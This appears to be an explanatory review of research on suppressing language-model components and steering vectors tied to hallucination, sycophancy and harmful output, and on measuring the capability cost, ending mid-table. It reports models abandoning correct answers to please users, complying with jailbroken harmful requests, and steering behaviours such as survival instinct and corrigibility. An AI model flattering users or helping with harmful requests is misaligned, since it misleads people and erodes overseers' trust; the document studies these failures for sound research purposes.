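# What it costs to suppress the parts of a language model linked to hallucination, sycophancy and harmful output

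## What does it mean to suppress a component linked to a failure?

A large language model is a neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. The resulting systems are useful, but they also invent facts, abandon correct answers when the user objects and, with some coaxing, help with requests they should refuse.

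Since about 2023, researchers have looked for parts of language models whose activity is associated with failures such as hallucination, sycophancy and harmful output, and have turned those parts down or off while the model runs. This requires no retraining and seems to change only the targeted behavior. But the same parts may also be used for other tasks, so suppressing them may take away some of the model's knowledge, reasoning, fluency or helpfulness. Most measurements of this loss come from open models of 2 to 70 billion parameters, because outsiders cannot change the activations of a model whose weights they do not have. It is mostly unknown how well the results apply to the largest commercial systems.

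### The parts of a model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token in the text. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It starts as an encoding of the token alone, and each layer adds to it. Layers pass results to one another only through these vectors. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta that appears often in this literature, each vector has 4,096 entries.

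Attention heads and feed-forward blocks both add to the stream. An attention head takes information from one token's stream and adds it to another's. Heads in the same layer work in parallel and add their outputs independently, so an experimenter can remove one and leave the others running. A feed-forward block (or MLP) works on one token at a time and consists of neurons. Each neuron computes a single number from the stream, called its activation, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to the stream. Google's Gemma 3 4B has 348,160 neurons. Models have fewer heads than neurons. Those studied in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) each had between 234 and 1,188 heads and feed-forward blocks combined.

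A direction is a vector v of length 1 in the same space as the residual stream. The projection of a state h onto it, v·h, measures how much of that direction h contains. Researchers care about directions because properties of the text (that it is in French, say, or that the user is asking for something dangerous) often seem to correspond to directions rather than to single neurons. One likely reason is superposition, in which a network represents more features (properties of its input) than it has dimensions. It does so by giving the features directions that are nearly but not exactly perpendicular, so they interfere with each other somewhat. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*, but noted that it is unclear how much carries over to real ones. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes how the packing in such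 toy networks grows tighter as each feature becomes rarer in the data.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to try to undo the packing by rewriting the model's activations as a few active parts out of many. Each part has its own direction, called a sparse-autoencoder feature. The word "component" means anything inside the model that someone can intervene on, including neurons, heads, directions and these features.

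### What counts as a failure

Hallucination, sycophancy and harmful output are ordinary terms, so experimenters have had to define them as things a program can count. They have not all used the same definitions.

Studies differ in what they count as a hallucination. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) asked a model each trivia question ten times and kept the questions it got wrong every time, with a wrong answer rather than "I don't know". A hallucination in this sense is a confident, repeatable error. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the work but scored an explicit refusal to answer as incorrect. Under that scoring, if suppressing a component makes a model reply "I don't know" more often, its score stays the same where it would have answered wrongly and falls where it would have answered correctly. *Do Hallucination Neurons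 Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) counted any answer that did not match the key, in tasks as far from trivia as legal holdings and code vulnerabilities, which makes hallucination mean nearly the same thing as error.

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, follow earlier work in separating sycophantic praise, or flattery, from sycophantic agreement, where a model changes an otherwise correct answer to match the user's view. They test agreement by adding a wrong opinion to the question ("I believe the answer is (B)"). Gao and colleagues instead reply to the model's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and count the correct answers that change to wrong ones. The two tests appear to involve different mechanisms inside the model. Chen and colleagues found that one set of attention heads carries a stated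 opinion, and that a different set is involved when the user only expresses doubt.

In practice, output counts as harmful if a judge, usually another language model, flags it. Gao and colleagues gave their models 390 forbidden questions inside jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training, and had GPT-4o judge the replies. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) used DeepSeek-V3, which agreed with a human rater on 91.6% of 200 sampled replies. They disagreed on about one in twelve, so small changes in a harm rate should be read with some caution.

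Gao and colleagues think these failures have a common cause, which they call over-compliance. This is a tendency to satisfy a request even when that means giving a false or unsafe answer.

### Predicting a failure and causing one

Finding a component that correlates with a failure is the easier half of the work. The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's activations whether its answer will be wrong. Gao and colleagues divided the length of the vector each neuron adds to the residual stream by the length of the whole block's output. They fed these ratios to a logistic regression with a penalty that drives most weights to zero, and fewer than one neuron in a thousand kept a nonzero weight. In Mistral 7B, a classifier using only those neurons distinguished hallucinated trivia answers from faithful ones with 78.4% accuracy, compared with 61.7% for the same number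 of random neurons.

A neuron's large weight shows only that its activity is correlated with the failure. The neuron could be active when the model is unsure, yet contribute nothing to the wrong answer. To show that a component causes a failure, an experimenter has to change it and see whether the behaviour changes. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) does this cleanly for neurons linked to invented references. The experimenters set the neurons to zero to see whether invention falls, and amplify them to see whether it rises. They also zero the same number of randomly chosen neurons, repeating this five times, to test whether any disturbance would have the same effect. Finally, they check that the output still has the required format, because a model that has broken down completely would also produce no false citations.

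Tests of this sort have given conflicting results for hallucination neurons. Gao and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3, and over-compliance generally rose with the factor. Vaddi and Vaddi zeroed neurons of the same kind in three models, and the hallucination rate changed by 0.0019, which was not statistically significant. They conclude that the neurons are "diagnostic markers" and not sufficient "causal levers". Cavus and colleagues found a small but significant effect, but turning the neurons off lowered accuracy rather than raising it, by 2.4 points in Gemma 3 4B and by 0.9 points in a medical variant of the same model. In Gemma 3 4B, turning off random neurons from the same layers was enough to lower accuracy by 1.4 points.

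Cavus and colleagues also offer a plausible explanation for the weak effects. Of the 22 neurons their probes selected in Gemma, 19 correlated strongly with neurons the probes had not selected. A sparse probe selects one neuron from a cluster of near-duplicates more or less arbitrarily, so switching that neuron off may leave the rest of the cluster performing the same function. This does not refute Gao and colleagues, who measured compliance rather than factual accuracy. But the label "hallucination neuron" describes what a neuron predicts, so switching one off may not stop the hallucinations. The looser term "failure-linked" covers both components that predict a failure and components that cause one.

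A component can help cause a failure and still be the wrong one to suppress, because the model may also need it for other tasks. In an activation patching experiment, Chen and colleagues copied activations from a run in which the model answered correctly into a run in which the user's wrong opinion had changed the answer, then measured how much this restored the correct answer. Patching some heads in later layers restored it. But these heads also mattered when the user gave no opinion and the experimenters only swapped the labels on the answers, so they retrieve answers in general. A few heads in earlier layers mattered only when the user had given an opinion. Both groups help cause the sycophantic answer, but only the earlier heads look removable without damaging the model's ability to answer questions.

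### The operations

Suppression can mean any of the operations below, where a(x) is a component's output on input x, z is a neuron's activation, h is the residual stream at one token, and v is a direction of length 1.

- Zero ablation: a(x) → 0
- Mean ablation: a(x) → ā, the average of a over a reference set of inputs
- Scaling: z → αz, with α below 1
- Subtracting a vector: h → h − cv, with c a fixed number
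- Projecting a direction out: h → h − (v·h)v
- Capping a projection at τ: h → h − max(v·h − τ, 0)v

Zero is an arbitrary value for a suppressed component, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out, even though it seems like the natural meaning of "off". Zero ablation can also push a model well outside its usual range of activations. Mean ablation removes only the information that varies from input to input and keeps whatever is constant.

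The measured damage can depend mostly on what value replaces the component's output. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish deletion, the loss of what the component carried about the input, from spoofing, the false information that the replacement value inserts. To isolate deletion as far as possible, they searched for the constant replacement that does the least harm. On a sentence-completion test in GPT-2 small, this constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation for the median component. Most of the damage from zeroing that component therefore came from the inserted value, not from losing the component's information. This is one narrow task in an old and very small model, but it is a reason to treat every zero-ablation figure with caution.

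Scaling a neuron by α = 0 is the same as zero ablation, and values between 0 and 1 reduce its activation without removing it. Projecting out a direction is like zeroing a neuron. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) applies the formula to a direction v linked to refusal, subtracting the whole component of h along v. The objection to zero ablation also applies here, because a projection of 0 may be as unusual for the model as a head whose output is set to zero.

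Capping reduces a state's projection to τ when it exceeds τ and otherwise leaves the state unchanged. It is the simplest conditional intervention, meaning an intervention that acts only when an activation crosses a threshold or a detector fires. *The Assistant Axis* instead sets a minimum for the projection onto a direction tied to the model's default persona.

### Where the vector comes from

Steering means changing a model's activations along a chosen direction while it runs. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, usually shortened to CAA, that has become a standard way to compute this direction, or steering vector. Turner, a co-author, writes in a blog post that early in 2023 a "cheese vector" made a maze-solving network ignore the cheese. Cruder vectors for GPT-2 XL, each computed from a single pair of prompts,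 came next. Two other groups independently developed much the same technique.

CAA uses hundreds of pairs. Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, and each ends with an answer letter: one with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, the other with the letter of its opposite. The experimenters record the residual stream at that letter, in one layer, then subtract and average over all N pairs:

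v_CAA = (1/N) Σ [h(question, answer showing the behaviour) − h(question, opposite answer)]

Since the prompts in a pair differ by a single letter, most of the information about the question itself cancels out. During generation, the experimenters multiply the vector by a coefficient and add it at every token after the user's prompt. The method is suppression when the coefficient is negative.

They built vectors for seven behaviours, including hallucination, sycophancy and refusal. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, subtracting the hallucination vector lowered the average probability of the hallucinating answer from 0.54 to 0.42. Subtracting the sycophancy vector lowered the average probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.56, but adding it also lowered the probability, to 0.60. Turner warns in a footnote that a vector does not necessarily produce the behaviour it is named after,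 and the sycophancy vector looks like an example.

The raw vectors also differ in length, so a coefficient of 1 can have a small effect in one layer and a large effect in another. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, therefore reports the length of the added vector as a fraction of the stream's typical length at that layer. This makes steering strengths comparable across layers and models. However, CAA still adds the same vector however much of the behaviour is already present, which *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) identifies as a limitation.

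### An example in two dimensions

Let v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1 because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and suppose that a high projection on v is associated with sycophancy. One input puts the residual stream at h = (2, 3), where the projection is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6. Another puts it at h = (1, 0.5), where the projection is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1. If sycophancy starts when the projection is above 3, only the first input produces it.

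| Operation | h = (2, 3) becomes | h = (1, 0.5) becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Projecting v out | (−0.16, 0.12) | (0.4, −0.3) |
| Subtracting 2v | (0.8, 1.4) | (−0.2, −1.1) |
| Ceiling of 3 | (1.64, 2.52) | (1, 0.5), unchanged |

The ceiling removes the excess of 0.6 from the first state and leaves the second alone. The subtraction takes 2 from both. This lowers the first state's projection from 3.6 to 1.6, as the experimenter wanted, but it also lowers the second's from 1 to −1, although that state had no problem. Later layers then receive a state that may have been rare in training. Projecting out also changes the second state, but by 1 instead of 2. If most of the questions a model receives are ordinary, a constant subtraction mostly disturbs inputs that didn't need correction.

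A ceiling leaves the activations from ordinary inputs unchanged only if their projections on v are below it. Because of superposition, a harmless input can have a high projection on v for reasons unrelated to sycophancy.

When suppressing a failure-linked component lowers a model's exam score by, say, five points, we need to ask how much of the drop comes from the method, how much from the trained model and how much from the task. The method may be at fault, as with the constant subtraction, and then a ceiling or a better replacement value would recover some of the points. The trained model may use the same component for the exam and for the failure, in which case any way of suppressing it will lower the score until someone trains the model differently. The task may also contribute to the drop. One of the tests that Gao and colleagues use gives the model false information, asks it to answer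 from that information, and counts doing so as a failure. But users want the model to answer from the text in the prompt when that text is right, so an intervention that doesn't distinguish true text from false will weaken the useful behavior along with the failure.

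## How is the capability cost measured?

Most researchers measure the loss in capability by running the model on a handful of standard tests, with and without the intervention, and reporting the difference in scores. This difference often varies between tests, so the reported loss depends heavily on which ones the researchers chose.

### What the usual tests pick up

MMLU tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The model answers each with one letter, which takes a single pass through the network. MMLU therefore takes little compute, but it can't detect damage that builds up over a long answer. Bhandari and Wade (2026) encountered an extreme case of this in *Steering Under Compression*. They added a steering vector only at the last token. Each new token is the last one when the model writes it, so the vector acts repeatedly during a long answer but only once on an MMLU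 question. MMLU accuracy stayed flat at every strength they tried. When they steered at all positions as a check, it fell from 0.80 to 0.36.

Other measures can worsen well before MMLU does. In *Beyond Bias Scores* (2026), Qwen 7B kept its MMLU score up to a steering strength of 2, but by then its perplexity had risen by 30%. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) also saw MMLU hold steady while the generated text collapsed. But *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that steering Llama 3.3 70B toward honesty lowered its MMLU score by 16 points, a sharper drop than on two tests of chat quality. The method corrects activations that fall on the wrong side of a boundary, and in this model activations from neutral text fell on that side too.

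A steering vector can also change a multiple-choice score without changing what the model knows, by pushing it toward one answer label. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) recommends plotting how often the model gives each label before and after steering, and rechecking tasks the model already did well.

Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts a text of T tokens:

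PPL = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens))

Perplexity can be measured without an answer key, and it responds to small disturbances. But it is an average, and most tokens in ordinary text are easy to predict, so severe damage to a few tokens can change it very little. Suppose steering makes a model forget five facts, and the probability of the five tokens that state them falls by a factor of 1,000. In a text of 1,000 tokens, perplexity rises by only 3.5%. It would rise by the same amount if every token became about 3.4% less likely, which few users would notice.

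Studies of compressed models, which have had some weights removed or stored at lower numerical precision, show that perplexity can be an unreliable measure of lost capability. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) found no useful perplexity threshold for telling when a small model had lost the meanings of rare words that it could still write. In *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), one compression method had better perplexity than another but did worse on all the numerical questions about finance.

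Perplexity can also be low when a model is confident but wrong. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, prove that if a transformer of a common type can confidently copy strings of any length from some pattern, there are other strings that it copies wrongly with perplexity almost as low. They test this with a long row of zeros and the same row ending in a one. A model that writes only zeros gets the final digit of the second row wrong, but one error barely changes the average over a long row.

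Researchers also use the word for two different measurements. Raj measures how well the steered model predicts a fixed set of Wikipedia text, while Izawa and colleagues measure how well the unsteered model predicts the steered model's output. Broken output can get a good score on the second measurement, because a phrase repeated over and over is easy to predict.

GSM8K is a set of grade-school maths problems. The model writes out its reasoning, and a program compares the final number with the answer key. Each step depends on the ones before it, so GSM8K is sensitive to damage that accumulates as the model writes. It is also sensitive to formatting. When Bhandari and Wade corrected the program that reads the answers, the grading of 1,644 answers changed. The answer key also contains mistakes. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes official solutions that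 treat percentage growth as linear.

Mistakes in the answer key mostly cancel out in a before-and-after comparison because the same key is used both times, but formatting errors don't, because steering can change how the model presents its answer. For example, if the scoring program takes the last number it finds, a model that gives the right answer and then mentions another number is marked wrong.

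IFEval tests instruction following with 541 prompts and 25 types of instruction that a program can check, such as staying under a word limit. It needs no judge, but *The Compliance Gap* (2026) points out that tests of this kind cover only instructions whose results are visible in the text. They also don't check the quality of the text, so 300 words of nonsense would pass a test for a 400-word limit.

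Researchers detect incoherent text by asking another language model to score its coherence. This is the most direct of the usual measures, but it is a poor substitute for checking whether the answers are right. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) compared coherence with accuracy in Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters and found correlations of about 0.30. Answers with a coherence score near 1 were right 30–35% of the time, compared with 70–90% for answers with a score of 5. The paper presents this as evidence that incoherence and lost reasoning occur together, which is fair on average. But a correlation of 0.30 means that coherence accounts for only about 9% of the variation in accuracy, and at least a tenth of the most coherent answers were wrong.

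Judge models also make errors. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) compared a judge model with human raters and found sufficient agreement on fluency, but less on whether the text followed the instruction. In 176 cases, the judge gave the top mark of 2 when the human raters gave a 1.

Studies of safety interventions also count refusals of harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything is safe but useless. The usual test is XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. It no longer separates the newest commercial models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found refusal rates below 3% on XSTest, while one of the same models refused about a third of a harder set called OR-Bench-Hard.

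*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) counts refusals of harmless prompts by searching for stock refusal phrases, because a safety classifier labels refusals as safe text and so can't be used to count them. But gibberish usually contains none of these phrases, so a model that an intervention has broken can appear willing to help.

### Cost at equal effect

These numbers mean little without the size of the behavioural change that came with them, because an intervention of zero strength causes no capability loss. If one method lowers a model's MMLU score by two points and another lowers it by four, the first may just be weaker. Strengthening it until it changes the behaviour as much as the second could make its MMLU loss the larger of the two.

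Bhandari and Wade therefore compare costs at matched effect. For each model they find the strength α* at which steering reaches a set fraction, usually half, of the largest behavioural change they observed. They then define the cost as

cost = capability(0) − capability(α*)

Steering the sentiment of three uncompressed models of 7 to 8 billion parameters lowered their GSM8K scores by 2 to 5 points.

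The rule failed for steering the length of the model's reasoning. At high strengths, every output either never ended or ended at once, empty. The length was then recorded as zero, which in three of four models was further from normal than steering had otherwise moved it. The rule therefore treated total failure as the largest effect and measured the capability cost at a strength where some outputs were already failing. That cost averaged 8 points where fewer than 5% of outputs failed near α* and 53 points where at least 30% did. Excluding every strength at which more than 10% of outputs failed made the results much more stable.

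The measured loss also depends on the model's starting score. Compressing Mistral 7B to 4 bits lowered its GSM8K score by 18 points before any steering. Steering then appeared to reduce the score less than it did in the uncompressed model, partly because the score had less room to fall. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) plots the effect of steering against its side effects over a range of strengths rather than relying on a single one.

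### Fixing the cost in advance

Raj first limits how much accuracy a model may lose, then measures how much steering can change its behaviour within that limit. The limits, or budgets, are 1, 3 and 5 percentage points on each of three protected benchmarks: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a text). The study applies CAA to four chat models, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. It covers seven behaviours: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown), survival instinct, a preference for immediate rewards, and a preference for coordinating with other AI systems.

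Raj builds each vector from one set of questions and uses another set to pick the layer where steering changes the behaviour most. At that layer, Raj tries four strengths in each direction and measures the protected benchmarks on roughly 1,500 questions each. Let L_k(α) be the lower 95% confidence bound on the change in accuracy on benchmark k at strength α. A setting is feasible at budget ε if

min over k of L_k(α) ≥ −ε

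A setting is feasible only if a pessimistic estimate of the capability loss on the worst of the three benchmarks stays within the budget. Raj picks the feasible setting with the largest behavioural change, or no steering if no other setting qualifies, and tests it unchanged on new questions. The setting passes if the lower confidence bound on the behavioural change is above zero and all three benchmarks again stay within the budget.

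Four models, seven behaviours and two directions (more of the behaviour or less of it) make 56 cases for each budget.

| Budget | Chose no steering | Chose steering | Survived on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 32 | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 1 | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 0 | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

On average, steering shifted the probability of the answer that shows the behaviour by almost the same amount on new questions (0.124) as on the questions Raj used for selection (0.125). At the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 settings still changed the behaviour, but only 9 stayed within the capability limit.

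MMLU often set the limit in Llama 3.1, and HellaSwag often did in the other three models. A study that protected only MMLU would probably have accepted some settings that Raj's rule rejects. The ranking of the models also changed with the budget. Mistral ranked first at a budget of 1 point, where 4 of its 5 settings survived, and last at 3 points, where 8 of 14 survived. With so few settings per model, this change in ranking could easily be due to chance.

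### Sampling error at the 1-point budget

Sampling error may explain much of the low survival rate at 1 point, so the rate may not show that steering almost always reduces capability. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much the measured accuracy of two versions of a model can differ by chance on the same N questions. If their true accuracy is equal, the variance of the measured difference is p/N, where p is the share of questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong.

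Small rounding errors can accumulate and flip some of a model's answers even when nothing important has changed. When Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B a second time, or with different software or hardware, between 1.3% and 2.8% of its answers flipped.

Suppose a steering vector does no real damage but flips 2.8% of answers. On 1,500 questions, the standard error is √(0.028/1,500), or 0.43 points, so the lower end of a 95% interval is about 0.85 points below the measured change. The interval stays within a 1-point budget only if the measured change is −0.15 points or better. The chance of that is about 64% each for MMLU and HellaSwag, and about 53% for ARC-Challenge, which has 1,172 new questions. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three benchmarks pass is only about 22%.

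A harmless intervention would therefore fail the 1-point test nearly four times in five, but would almost always pass at 3 points. These estimates are rough, because Kübler and colleagues measured flips on other benchmarks and steering may flip more or fewer answers. But they show that a survival rate of 9 in 24 is compatible with very little real loss. Raj acknowledges that the low rate may partly reflect conservative confidence bounds.

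Raj's selection rule adds to the problem because it picks the feasible setting with the largest behavioural change, so some of the chosen settings will have passed by luck and will fail on new questions. In the 32 cases where the method chose no steering, Raj's sample could not establish a loss below one point at any of the strengths tried. This does not show that the loss exceeded one point at every strength. With 10,000 questions per benchmark and the same flip rate, the interval would reach only a third of a point below the measured change, and a 1-point budget would be a meaningful test. Kübler and colleagues used about 25,000 questions and could confirm that a loss of 0.79 points in a compressed setup of Llama 3.1 8B was real.

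### Losses outside the protected benchmarks

Raj also tested the settings for the 3-point budget on tasks that weren't used to choose them. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.63% on average, and GSM8K accuracy fell by 10.24 points. Both losses tended to be larger with stronger steering. The GSM8K loss is more than three times the budget, so limiting the drop in multiple-choice scores guarantees little about a task where the model has to write out its reasoning.

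The size of that loss is uncertain because the test had only 64 questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of an accuracy s on n independent questions as √(s(1−s)/n). For a model that gets 80% right on 64 questions, that is 5 percentage points. The confidence interval supported a loss in only 14 of Raj's 56 conditions and included zero in the other 42. Averaging over the conditions reduces the uncertainty, but by less than if each condition had used different questions, because Raj used the same 64 every time. The average loss is probably real, but it could be several points larger or smaller than measured.

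Raj then had the models write free-form answers to 24 prompts each for sycophancy, refusal and hallucination. GPT-5.6 Sol scored each answer from 0 to 4 for how strongly it showed the behaviour, without being told which answers came from steered models.

| Behaviour | Steered away from it | No steering | Steered toward it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
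| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Steering changed sycophancy as intended, but the hallucination score rose whether Raj steered toward hallucination or away from it. The same hallucination vectors had shifted answers as intended in 7 of 8 cases on two-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. So a vector that reduces hallucination on multiple-choice questions can fail to reduce it in free text, or slightly increase it. But the difference of 0.22 is small, and Raj did not check the judge's scores against human ratings.

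Llama 3.1 was still generating text after 4,096 tokens on 7 of 24 prompts when Raj steered it away from refusing, and on 5 of 24 when steered toward hallucination. Raj removed those prompts before the judge scored anything, so the averages above leave out the worst outputs. Both settings had met the 3-point limit when Raj chose them, because that limit was checked on single-letter answers, which can't run on.

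### Controls for the direction

Steering vectors need the same kind of check as the neurons linked to fake citations, which the experimenters compared with randomly chosen ones. Raj compared each of the 109 distinct steering settings with 20 control vectors of each of these kinds:

- Random directions with the same length as the real vector. If these worked equally well, only the size of the disturbance would matter.
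- Label-shuffled directions. Raj computed these from the same pairs of examples, but swapped the two members of a pair with probability one half. They test whether the examples and the averaging produce the effect without the correct labels.
- KL-matched directions. These are random directions, rescaled until they disturb the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the real vector does.

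KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If p₀ gives the model's next-token probabilities without steering and p₁ gives them with steering, then

KL(p₀ ‖ p₁) = Σ p₀(x) log(p₀(x)/p₁(x))

where the sum runs over all tokens x. Raj averaged this over 48 prompts about the other six behaviours.

The real vectors changed the behaviour by 0.124 on average, while the controls barely changed it. Out of 109 settings, the real vector had a larger effect than the 97.5th percentile of its random directions in 105, its KL-matched directions in 92, and its label-shuffled directions in 79. Neither the size of the vector nor general disruption explains the effect.

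These comparisons cover only behaviour. They don't show whether a random vector of the same length would have lowered the MMLU score as much, so they can't separate the effect of this particular direction from the effect of disturbing the model at all. To attribute a capability loss to a failure-linked direction, researchers would have to run the capability tests on the controls too.

*SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) studied how much such controls can distinguish by comparing one anti-sycophancy vector in Qwen3 14B with 960 others, all KL-matched. Random directions produced 26.5% of the real vector's effect on average, even though a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is almost exactly perpendicular to the real one. Directions with a cosine of about 0.3 to the real vector (1 means the same direction, 0 perpendicular) produced 73% of its effect. Beating random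 directions is therefore weak evidence that the experimenters have found exactly the right direction.

Label-shuffled vectors can be too similar to the real one. If most pairs of examples differ along the same line, swapping the labels in some pairs shortens the average but leaves much of it on that line, and rescaling then restores its length. Luo and colleagues found that a quarter of their shuffled vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the real vector, and 4 of 320 had a larger effect. They tested one behaviour in one layer of one model, so these proportions may not apply elsewhere. Some of Raj's shuffled controls were probably near-copies too, which may be why Raj's vectors beat their shuffled controls less often than the others.

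A control direction can't show whether steering changed the intended behaviour. For example, a vector that makes a model disagree with everyone will also lower its sycophancy score. To test for this, Luo and colleagues asked about each of 64 facts twice, once with a user who was wrong and once with a user who was right. They used two models, Qwen3 14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and two ways of scoring the probabilities of the answers. Steering improved the scores when the user was wrong in all four combinations of model and scoring method, but it lowered the scores when the user was right in three of them.

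In the free-text results, by contrast, DeepSeek corrected wrong users more often and did no worse with users who were right, according to three human raters, while Qwen hardly changed. Luo and colleagues had also planned to use an automatic judge, but it agreed too poorly with the raters to support firm conclusions. On the probability scores, testing only wrong users would have shown a success every time and missed the loss with users who were right. MMLU would miss that loss too, because its questions don't include a user's opinion.

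## What does suppressing hallucination-linked components cost?

A model can do three things with a factual question: answer it correctly, answer it wrongly, or decline to answer. If R, W and A are the shares of questions with each outcome, then

R + W + A = 1

Accuracy measures R and a hallucination rate usually measures W, so neither number alone shows what an intervention did. *KGHaluBench* (2026) tested models on questions about people, places and other entities. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both answered 38.8% of the questions correctly, but Llama hallucinated on 30.0% and Gemma on 58.7%. Llama's hallucination rate was lower because it declined about 31% of the questions, while Gemma declined less than 3%.

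Many users would be pleased if suppressing a component made Gemma behave more like Llama, but the same intervention could also turn correct answers into abstentions. A hallucination rate wouldn't include those lost answers.

### How Gao and colleagues chose their neurons

Gao and colleagues trained their classifier on 1,000 questions that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong, all from the trivia dataset TriviaQA. The training data included no answers in which the model said it didn't know.

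GPT-4o then marked the tokens that state the answer, rather than filler such as "The answer is". Gao and colleagues averaged each neuron's contribution (its share of the feed-forward block's output) over the answer tokens, and separately over all other tokens. The classifier had to output 1 for the answer tokens of a wrong response and 0 for everything else, including the answer tokens of right responses. This should exclude neurons that are active whenever the model states a fact or writes a sentence, since suppressing those would damage the model most.

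The number of neurons depends on a penalty λ, because training minimises

prediction error + λ Σ |θ_j|

where θ_j is the weight on neuron j. A larger λ leaves fewer neurons with a nonzero weight. Gao and colleagues tried several values and picked the one with the highest sum of two scores: detection accuracy on held-out answers, and performance on TriviaQA with the selected neurons suppressed. They wanted to avoid including neurons that the model needs for language in general. This is a sensible precaution, but it means that a good TriviaQA score under suppression is not independent evidence of a low cost, since they chose the neurons partly to produce one.

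The researchers tested the classifiers on new trivia questions and on questions about things that don't exist, such as a medicine with an invented name. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Model | Neurons selected per million | Trivia: selected (random) | Invented things: selected (random) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 350 | 78.4% (61.7%) | 91.1% (80.9%) |
| Mistral Small 24B | 10 | 81.0% (61.1%) | 86.6% (57.4%) |
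| Gemma 3 4B | 100 | 76.9% (62.0%) | 71.9% (56.9%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 180 | 83.6% (65.2%) | 95.9% (58.2%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20 | 70.1% (56.1%) | 43.1% (50.6%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 82.7% (68.4%) | 96.7% (69.6%) |

On trivia questions, the selected neurons outperformed the same number of random neurons by 14 to 20 points in every model. On questions about invented things, they did even better in some models, but in Llama 3.1 8B they did worse than both random neurons and guessing. The selected neurons carry information about wrong answers, but not always about every kind.

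### What the compliance tests measured

Gao and colleagues intervened only on neurons with a positive weight, meaning those more active in wrong answers. They scaled these neurons by factors from 0 to 3 and tested four kinds of over-compliance: accepting a false premise, answering from false text in the prompt, giving up a right answer when the user objects, and helping with a harmful request.

For each unit increase in the factor, compliance rose by an average of about 3.0 percentage points in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. If the relationship were linear, switching the neurons off completely would lower compliance by only 2 or 3 points. The actual curves are less regular. In Gemma 3 4B, for example, sycophancy rose and then fell as the factor increased.

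Some of these tests can't distinguish less compliance from less ability. In the test with false text, compliance is the benchmark's own accuracy, meaning how often the model picks the option that the text supports. A model that had become worse at reading would also pick that option less often. If suppression made the model lose the right answers it was least confident in, the sycophancy score might fall too, because those are probably the answers it would have given up most easily.

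The sycophancy test could easily have measured capability too. Its questions come from MMLU, TriviaQA and three other benchmarks, and the model answers each one before the user objects. The accuracy of those first answers at each scaling factor would have shown how suppression affected capability, but Gao and colleagues report only how often the answers changed. They report no general capability test, and they use random neurons as a baseline for detection but not for scaling. They write that simple suppression or amplification is insufficient, and that the difficulty is reducing hallucination while keeping the model helpful.

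### Right answers lost in the replication

Cavus and colleagues measured accuracy with hallucination-linked components suppressed. They tested Gemma 3 4B on trivia and its medical variant, MedGemma 4B, on biomedical questions from BioASQ, using 500 questions per condition and five random seeds.

| Model and questions | Unmodified | Selected neurons off | Selected neurons doubled | Random neurons |
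|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 0.496 | 0.472 | 0.490 | 0.482 |
| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 0.486 | 0.477 | 0.467 | 0.504 |

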